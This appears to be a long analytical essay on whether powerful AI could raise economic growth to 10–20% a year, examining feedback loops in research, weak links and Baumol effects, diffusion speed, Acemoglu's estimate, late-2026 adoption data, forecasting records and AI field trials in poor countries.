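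Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms affect further discovery both directly and by producing more capable AI that helps with research. Progress accelerates if the strengths of these two effects add up to more than 1. If the direct effect is 0.6, for example, the effect through AI needs to exceed only 0.4. They build on Davidson and co-authors (2026), who treat AI as one sector in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy. Higher output can pay for more chips and data, which would ease some of the bottlenecks. This loop is probably much slower, because building power stations and chip factories takes longer than rewriting software.

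Amodei believes in the loop but expects other limits to weaken its effect. He writes in the January essay, in a passage quoted by Lockwood, that the loop is getting stronger every month and that AI may be only one to two years from building its successor on its own. Yet in remarks summarised by Summify, he expects growth of 10–20% a year, not 300%, noting that computing power grows only about threefold a year. This fits the limits to AI-driven science that he set out in 2024.

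Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make a similar, more general point in *From AGI to ASI*. Self-improvement could in principle make growth rates rise without limit, but in finite systems friction usually slows growth long before that, bending the curve into an S shape. They add that nobody knows when this slowdown would come for AI research. It could come after AI has already changed the economy beyond recognition, so an eventual slowdown doesn't imply that growth will be modest.

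### Research or ordinary work

Amodei mostly writes about AI as a source of discoveries. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from research.

Anthropic's own economists have produced some support for this. *What will our economic future look like?* describes a model of the US economy up to 2030, and the technical report behind it concludes that faster discovery of new ideas has a "relatively small" effect on growth. But four years is a short time for new ideas to affect growth, and more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

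The history of automation also supports Erdil and Barnett, at least in part. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those improvements would have added less and less to productivity.

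But those machines improved because people had new ideas. If AI took over every job it could and technology then stopped improving, output would rise only once. Research matters more for whether fast growth lasts, but I think Erdil and Barnett are probably right about the first few years, since a company can automate its invoices much sooner than it can sell a drug that AI has just discovered.

### Weak links

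In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones uses the accident to illustrate weak links, which are tasks that other tasks cannot replace. Just as a perfect engine does not make up for a broken seal, a company with brilliant AI engineers may still have to wait for a building permit or an electrician.

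Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI could well accelerate growth, but that weak links will delay the large gains until machines can do the vast majority of tasks. He draws the comparison with computers: people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert, for example, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

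A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose machines do tasks that make up 90% of the economy and people do the other 10%. Let A be productivity in the automated tasks, H productivity in the human tasks, and Y total output:

Y = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1/H)

At the start, A, H and Y all equal 1. If machines become 10 times as productive and people stay the same, output rises 5.3-fold. It rises 9.2-fold if machines become 100 times as productive, and 9.9-fold if they become 1,000 times as productive. Unless people also become more productive, output can't rise more than 10-fold, because the human tasks alone would use up the available time. After the 100-fold improvement, doubling people's productivity would nearly double output, while doubling the machines' productivity would raise it by about 4%.

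Spending would shift in the same direction, with human tasks rising from 10% of spending to 92% once machines had become 100 times as productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Goods that machines make well become cheap, so people spend more of their income on everything else. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper while child care has become more expensive.

A 10-fold rise in output over 10 years would still mean average growth of 26% a year, which is more than Amodei suggests. Over 30 years, it would mean 8%. After that, growth would depend on how fast people got better at the remaining tasks. Very fast growth for a decade is therefore possible even with weak links, but it would be temporary unless machines eventually took over those tasks too.

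### How easily people can switch

The ceiling in the example depends on how easily people can replace one task or product with another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and automated goods become 10% cheaper relative to other goods, people buy roughly 5% more of them relative to the others. The formula above assumes σ = 0.5. More generally, if machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of spending, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

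The table shows the result for different values. The first two rows come from Jones and Tonetti, and the third applies their formula to the example.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.007-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.14-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| The 90% in the example | 2.2-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

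If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%, and infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by about 18%.

These results are hard to reconcile with Amodei's growth figures. Growth of 10–20% a year would multiply output by 2.6 to 6.2 in a decade. Automating cognitive work alone would produce that increase only if σ were about 0.70 to 0.82. The calculation leaves out new investment and new discoveries, both of which Amodei relies on. But it suggests that growth this fast would require either that powerful AI (his "country of geniuses in a datacenter") transform physical work too, or that people change what they buy.

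There is fairly good evidence that σ has been low. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These measure how easily capital replaces labour, which should be somewhat easier than replacing one task with another. Another piece of evidence is that the share of business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% to 3.0% between the late 1990s and the 2020s, even though computing power grew enormously. If people could easily have replaced other things with computing, they would probably have spent a larger share of their income on it.

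It is less clear that σ would stay low. The estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some tasks, and people might find more substitutes if they had decades to adjust. Someone who can't get a human tutor may be happy with an AI tutor, and a family that can't afford restaurant meals may buy a cooking robot. Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed set of tasks. They considered a version in which people invent new kinds of goods, but left it for future research because it made the model much more complicated.

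### Whether machines can take over the last tasks

Robots would raise output in this example more than better software would. If they took over half of the tasks people still do and were 100 times as productive at them, output would rise about 17-fold instead of 9-fold, and the ceiling would rise to 20-fold. If they took over all of those tasks, there would be no ceiling, and a 100-fold improvement in machines would raise output 100-fold.

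In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth depends heavily on whether machines can do the last few per cent of tasks. If 5% of tasks always need people, infinite automation of the rest raises output about 3.6-fold at their preferred σ, and growth later falls to the rate at which people improve, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. When they base the model on the past record of American business as a whole, the two futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, so growth statistics in the coming decades might not show which one the world is heading for. Their examples of tasks that may long need people include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

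Physical work may be the last to be automated. According to Moravec's paradox, tasks that people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often hard for machines, while mathematics and logic are comparatively easy for them. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives a numerical example in which replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can do the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

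The 80-year gap depends mostly on how fast computing is assumed to grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies computing power by about 1.5 each year and higher investment by another 2.5. At that pace, the wait for physical automation in Bara's example would be about 14 years. If more efficient algorithms raised total growth to tenfold a year, as they estimate for AI in general, the wait would be 8 years. Bara's numbers are rough illustrations, and robots need motors and hands as well as computing. Still, it would be a mistake to count on physical work holding back growth for most of a century.

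Some tasks may stay human because people prefer that a human do them. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines can already pour coffee well, yet Starbucks paid its baristas in Washington, DC, an average of $17.47 an hour plus tips in 2023. Better robots would not remove this kind of weak link. But customers who pay extra for a human barista get something they value, so slower measured growth would partly reflect their own choice.

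Checking AI's work could be another weak link. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify what AI systems have done and to take responsibility for it. Companies could use AI to check AI, but they warn that the checker may have the same blind spots. Verification does not always need people, since a computer can check a formal proof, as in the mathematics results described earlier, but few business decisions can be checked that way. How quickly AI raises output will therefore depend partly on how much work people can make checkable or are willing to accept unchecked.

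### How fast the weak links give way

Economists who agree about weak links can still disagree by decades about how long they last. Jones and Tonetti simulate two main cases. If automation continues at its past pace, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6% by 2030 and almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this last result mainly shows that the model leaves out physical limits.

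The faster case is already behind schedule, because it starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020. The slower case also has a weakness. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which of a long list of tasks machines performed in each period, an approach they call "heroic". In the baseline, machines in American business got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. This problem doesn't refute the general idea of weak links, but it makes the dates much less reliable.

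Critics on the optimistic side mostly object to the timing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, reports 13% growth by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Recent progress in AI gives him a reasonable case for cognitive work, but it is weaker evidence that the work of electricians and nurses will be automated that early.

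Anthropic's own scenarios cover much of this range. AI would raise US GDP in 2030 by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32.4% in the extreme one. Growth reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario, at 15% a year. That scenario requires AI that outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge work, quick adoption, and probably AI that improves itself. Jones and Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the review of growth models cited above, helped develop the model behind the scenarios, so it is hard to dismiss as the work of one side. Some reviewers nevertheless thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

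Even without highly capable robots, the model's 32.4% figure is well above the 18% that Jones and Tonetti get from infinitely productive cognitive work at their preferred σ. The extreme scenario must therefore rely on easier substitution, a larger share of knowledge work, or extra growth from investment and new ideas. Capable robots would raise the figure further, but only if they arrived before 2030.

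The research organisation RAND produced a lower estimate by comparing a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Full autonomy would add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. RAND treats this as an upper bound on the benefits because the estimate assumes the AI is safe and companies deploy it successfully.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They doubt that it will come soon, because they think five things would all have to go right:

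- machines automate work quickly across the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce;
- there are enough buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain;
- AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

The first condition depends on adoption, which can be slow even when the technology works. The second is the weak-link problem from the buyer's side. If people spend most of their extra income on human care or scarce land, cheaper machine-made goods add less to growth. The fifth may be unnecessary, since Trammell and Korinek think fully automating production could raise growth dramatically without it. AI that could automate research would probably automate a lot of other work too, so someone who expects the fifth condition to be met has reason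 to be more optimistic about the first.

Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if Amodei is right, because growth of 10% or 12% would be within his range.

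## How quickly the economy takes up AI

Amodei's third premise is that the economy takes up AI quickly. He argues for it only briefly, though many economists who doubt his growth figures disagree with him on this point. Moll and Imas, for example, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags". A machine that can do a task adds nothing to output until somebody uses it for that task, and using it well may require changing many other things first.

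### Four stages with four speeds

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four steps from a discovery to its economic effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products from it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. Economists call the last two steps diffusion. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan gives each step its own example, measure and limits on speed, roughly as follows.

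| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Real work demands reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
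| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A company can release a much better model overnight, but products built on it take longer because a capable model may still be unreliable. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it finishes the job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Developers often have to find the remaining errors through real use, which is slow when errors do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road.

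Adoption can look faster than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But computers were expensive, while trying a chatbot is free. In Narayanan's slides, use is just 0.5–3.5% of work hours, and the resulting gain in labour productivity is 0.125–0.875 percentage points. This implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work where people used it. The early uses were also easy ones. Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

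Reorganising work is usually the slowest stage. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* draws on interviews with institutions that help firms adopt AI. These institutions report that managers are unsure AI will pay for itself and tend to underestimate how much of the firm it would change. Many firms also lack skilled staff and usable data. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations never write down much of what their employees know, so an AI system may have to learn it separately at each organisation.

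New firms could avoid some of this delay. A company founded around AI has no old routines to change, and it can take customers from slower rivals. This should work better in software or advertising than in hospitals, schools and government offices, which a start-up cannot easily replace.

### Electricity and the productivity J-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that almost four decades passed between the opening of Edison's first power station and clear productivity gains from electricity in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave machines their own motors and laid out the building around the production line. They also had to hire and train people differently, because workers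 in the new factories had more autonomy.

This history suggests that a technology can lower measured productivity before raising it. For example, a firm's 100 employees might make 100 units a month. If the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90, measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. If the ten then return to production and the firm makes 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third, and part of that gain comes from the earlier, uncounted work.

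Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), after its shape on a graph. They estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above its official level if the hidden investment connected with computers and software were counted.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed. But a disappointing technology would also produce weak figures, so the theory needs other evidence. If the curve applies to AI, firms should now be spending heavily on retraining and redesign as well as on AI subscriptions, and the firms that started earliest should be the first to see productivity gains.

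### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from histories like this one that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people will remain in control of it and that its effects will depend on how institutions use it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They also think AI's effects would still arrive slowly if laboratory progress were very fast, because most of the limits lie outside the AI systems and a system cannot remove them by improving itself.

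In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of the thesis, which is that a long causal chain links better AI to its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They accept that many readers find this almost tautological. That makes the thesis hard to reject, but the causal chain alone doesn't show whether diffusion will take five years or fifty. The estimate of decades comes from comparing AI with earlier technologies.

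*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum GreaterWrong, disputes that comparison. It accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not mean AI will continue to behave like past technologies. The objection has some merit. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft the training material and answer the staff's questions. AI should therefore spread faster than electricity did, although it still cannot grant itself a licence, accept legal liability or make a hospital trust it.

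Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes like this one depend more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts. They are probably right about forecasts for 2050, which nobody can yet test, but figures on adoption and productivity can settle much of the dispute about the next few years.

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI "transformative" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect the economy to take up AI only as fast as people and organisations change. They now plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The three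 also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

They also cite "Machines of Loving Grace" as an example of technological determinism, meaning the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. This describes the essay poorly, since Amodei lists "constraints from humans" among the five things that limit what intelligence can do and doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a year. He and his critics agree that institutions slow technology down, but differ over how long. Amodei expects many constraints to give way within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

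The two sides have moved quite close together on medicine. Kapoor and colleagues write that the analysis should start by pointing to slow clinical trials, and that the next question is how to speed up testing, for example with computer simulations. Amodei's June 2026 proposals for reforming drug regulation start from the same question.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

When the essay came out, the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of it but wrote that he sees human imperfections, institutions and laws as "more binding than Dario does" (*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, Marginal Revolution, 2024). A few months later, he set out his reasons in full in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), where he guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point.

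He argues that much of the American economy consists of government bodies and subsidised sectors that will be slow to use AI or will use it badly. He suggests convincing people in the AI industry of this by having them sit through a university faculty senate meeting. As AI improves, these sectors will make up a growing share of the economy, for the weak-link reasons given in the previous section. People also become the weakest members of any team they form with AI. A worker who cannot tell a brilliant answer from a good one gains little from a better model.

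Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that extra intelligence does not raise productivity much. But this compares people within the human range, who all work at about the same speed, so it is little evidence of what millions of AI copies could do working together around the clock. He also observed in February 2025 that market prices did not reflect expectations of a rapid transformation. That was reasonable evidence then, but traders can be as wrong about AI as other forecasters.

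Cowen has better support from history. Conversable Economist shows that American income per person has grown at close to 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. Cowen admits that he cannot fully explain why growth has been so steady, and he warns against trusting forecasts far from 2% made by people who can't explain it either. Each major technology may mostly replace the fading contribution of the one before. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still mainly keep growth from slowing.

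Cowen thinks that an extra half a percentage point of annual growth would, with compounding, make the world very different after a few decades. The effect on income alone would be smaller than that suggests, since growth of 2.5% a year instead of 2% would make people about 16% richer after 30 years. That gain is worth having, but 2.5% is far below Amodei's 10–20% a year.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he also rejected growth models in which more researchers almost automatically produce faster growth, saying that the quality of the best people and of institutions matters more. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, makes a related argument about Amodei's "country of geniuses", saying that the world has already added a great many researchers and their ideas still run into barriers when people try to apply them.

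Views on this also differ within Anthropic. In March 2025 Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* described Clark, one of the company's co-founders, as "relatively bearish" on growth from AI. Charles Jones, who developed the weak-link argument, now works there too. According to *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article, Jones finished the article before Anthropic approached him and became a paid employee on 30 June 2026. In the article he treats normal technology and rapid acceleration as the two ends of the plausible range, and expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall between them.

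### Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

His method relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. For small improvements, the economy's productivity gain equals the share of the economy that improves multiplied by the average cost saving there. If bakeries make up 1% of the economy and their costs fall by 10%, the economy gains 0.1%. Acemoglu reached his two inputs as follows:

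1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of the economy.
3. In those tasks AI would save about 27% of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. The productivity gain is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66%.

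He then cut the figure to about 0.53% because he expected later tasks to be harder for AI than the ones researchers had studied. His arithmetic is sound, so the result depends on the inputs. The table keeps his method but changes the inputs.

| Share of the economy affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
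| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | 1.4% |

Acemoglu's low figure comes mostly from his assumption that firms would use AI for less than a quarter of the tasks it could affect. If they used it for all of those tasks, the gain would be more than four times as large. If the saving on each task also doubled, the gain would be about nine times as large, slightly above Cowen's half point a year. Acemoglu took the fraction from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to build a costly system for each task. General-purpose models make many new uses much cheaper to set up, so the fraction now looks too low.

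Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which could help with an email or a customer's question but could not work alone for hours. His method also leaves out tasks and products that do not exist yet, as well as faster science, the main source of growth in Amodei's argument. Acemoglu did discuss new tasks, but warned that some, such as manipulating people online, could raise GDP while making people worse off.

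No inputs could make the formula produce Amodei's growth rates. If AI affected every task and eliminated all of its cost, the formula would give a gain of 100%. Together with ordinary growth of 2% a year, that would multiply output by about 2.4 in a decade, before any extra investment, whereas growth of 10% a year would multiply it by 2.6. This isn't evidence against Amodei, because the method works only for small changes. It is sensible for estimating what the chatbots of 2024 could do for existing jobs, but not for judging whether powerful AI would transform the economy.

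### The economy in late 2026

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the American evidence in the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, mostly using data available in June 2026. They found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on national productivity to be small so far. Productivity growth had recently picked up, but they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI.

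AI is having a much clearer effect on investment. Carollo and colleagues describe a boom in data-centre construction, which has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs. This construction adds to GDP as it happens, whether or not the finished centres make anybody more productive. Growth figures can therefore improve because firms expect AI to be useful, before they know whether it is.

AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. That is about a third of 1% of US GDP of roughly $30 trillion, and some of the revenue comes from abroad. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, but even a benefit three times the price would be about 1% of GDP.

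Todd also reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, already above the 4.6% that Acemoglu expected after ten years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Acemoglu's covers tasks where AI saves money, weighted by their value, while Todd's may include uses that save almost nothing, such as asking a chatbot one question. Still, Acemoglu's estimate of adoption was evidently too cautious. Multiplying 5.7% by his estimated cost saving gives a productivity gain of only 0.8%, which would be easy to miss in national statistics.

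Firms still use AI lightly partly because it often falls short of the standard they need. A recent example is the AI-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected for Kapoor and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor give an older example from law. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. It is much harder to measure how well a model prepares a legal filing, because there is no single correct answer. Automating such work would change the profession far more than automating the sorting of legal requests.

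Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with improved models, which may do better. For now, a benchmark score is a poor guide to how much work a firm can hand over to AI. A draft that is mostly right can save an employee a lot of time, but the firm still needs the employee to find the errors.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little.

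Forecasts sometimes greatly underestimated AI's capabilities. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

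Revenue forecasts were mostly too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed it about half a year early. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year could prove too high.

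Leaders of AI companies have been slightly too optimistic in their forecasts. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in 6 to 18 months. In January 2026, Amodei said powerful AI could be one to two years away. Allowing for it to take up to three times as long gives a range from early 2027 to early 2032. Arrival in that range would still make his forecast impressively accurate for its kind, but the forecast covers only what AI can do, not how quickly the economy takes it up.

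Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. They deserve only a little credit, because optimists such as Todd expected the same, so the result cannot show whose theory of growth is better. The forecasts that could show this are about the 2030s.

*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports that about 80% of economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like that of 2026. AI experts, superforecasters and the public gave almost the same answer. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects American growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. That is well above the recent trend but less than half the low end of Amodei's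 range.

These expectations deserve some scepticism, because several of the same groups have just been badly wrong about AI's capabilities. Any who expect little economic change by 2030 because they think AI will improve slowly should revise their forecasts. But AI's unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics has little bearing on forecasts that assume firms and governments will be slow to change.

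By a rough calculation, fast adoption alone could raise annual growth from 2% to about 3%, close to Levanon's forecast. Suppose the share of work tasks done with AI doubles every two years from 5.7% at the end of 2025, which is close to Todd's forecast of 12% by 2027. The share would pass half in 2032, a much faster change than factories' adaptation to electricity. At Acemoglu's cost saving, the added use would raise productivity by about 6% over those six years, or roughly one percentage point a year. For cost savings alone to raise growth to 10%, AI would have to make those tasks almost free. Reaching Amodei's figures would therefore also require AI to take over most of the remaining work, or to produce discoveries that firms can use almost as quickly as AI makes them.

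## Whether poor countries would catch up

Catch-up growth can be very fast because copying a method is cheaper than inventing it. Farms and factories in poor countries can adopt machines that other countries took a century to develop.

Amodei's fourth premise is that poor countries share in the gains from AI. It combines his forecast that half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years with his "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth. He thinks it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for everyone else.

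### Getting treatments to the poorest countries

Amodei points out that top-down campaigns eliminated smallpox and have nearly eliminated polio and guinea worm. He expects AI to plan such campaigns better than people do, and he expects new inventions to make them simpler. A one-time malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than a drug people need after every infection. Releasing mosquitoes that cannot carry a disease might take only a few central decisions.

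Smallpox only partly supports Amodei's timetable. The intensified worldwide campaign took about ten years, from 1967 to 1977, which fits. But Edward Jenner had tested the vaccine in 1796, so many poor countries waited more than 170 years for that campaign. Polio shows that a campaign can stall near the end. The global effort began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, yet the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. This was partly because armed groups made it unsafe for vaccinators to reach some children, a problem that better epidemic modeling would not have solved.

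Whether half is realistic also depends on which benefits turn out to be largest. Vaccines and tablets are easier to deliver in poor countries than a cancer treatment that needs a specialist hospital or a therapy for ageing that requires years of monitoring.

### Field experiments with AI

AI could also help deliver health care and education by giving advice where doctors and teachers are scarce. The most careful test took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya where most patients see clinical officers rather than doctors. A tool called AI Consult reads an officer's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared 39,849 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

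A randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. It followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers, while 51 worked without it. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of visits with AI and 2.0% without it. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the difference was not statistically significant and that hospitalisations and deaths were similar. But officers with the tool kept more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and wrote sounder treatment plans.

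The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because so few treatments failed in either group. A rough calculation that treats every patient as independent suggests the result is compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer failures with the tool to two-fifths more. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool ran on GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that may still make little measurable difference where most patients recover anyway.

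Other experiments tested AI on simpler jobs. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes the first five in the table, and the last comes from *Beyond Listenership* (2025).

| Where | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Taught mathematics by text message on basic phones, in two half-hour sessions a week for eight months | Nearly a full year of learning, for about $5 a pupil |
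| Kenya | Answered mothers' questions, in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
| Bangladesh | Examined medical images for a complication of diabetes | Nearly 40% more patients screened per day |
| Telangana, India | Forecast the weather for small farmers | Some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms; others saved as much as $560 |
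| Kenya | Advised small business owners over WhatsApp | Helped businesses that were already doing well, but not the less profitable ones |
| A maternal health programme | Chose which mothers needed extra contact, in a randomised trial with over 34,000 participants | Better knowledge, and higher iron and calcium intake after birth |

The Ghanaian result is impressive for about 35 hours of tutoring, and at $5 a pupil, even a very poor school system could consider such a program. The Kenyan business result is more worrying for catch-up growth. The owners who gained were better at choosing and applying the advice, so a tool available to everyone may still help the strongest firms most.

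These are also mostly success stories, chosen from thousands of pilots. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. It also gives examples of tools that worked poorly in new settings. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting was unsuitable.

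### What 20% growth would achieve

Amodei writes that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years, and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level. He puts GDP per head at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. China's was about $13,000 when he wrote. The table assumes the growth is in income per head.

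| Starting income per head | After 10 years at 10% | After 5 years at 20% | After 10 years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $5,200 | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| $5,000 | $13,000 | $12,400 | $31,000 |
| $10,000 | $25,900 | $24,900 | $61,900 |
| $13,000 | $33,700 | $32,300 | $80,500 |

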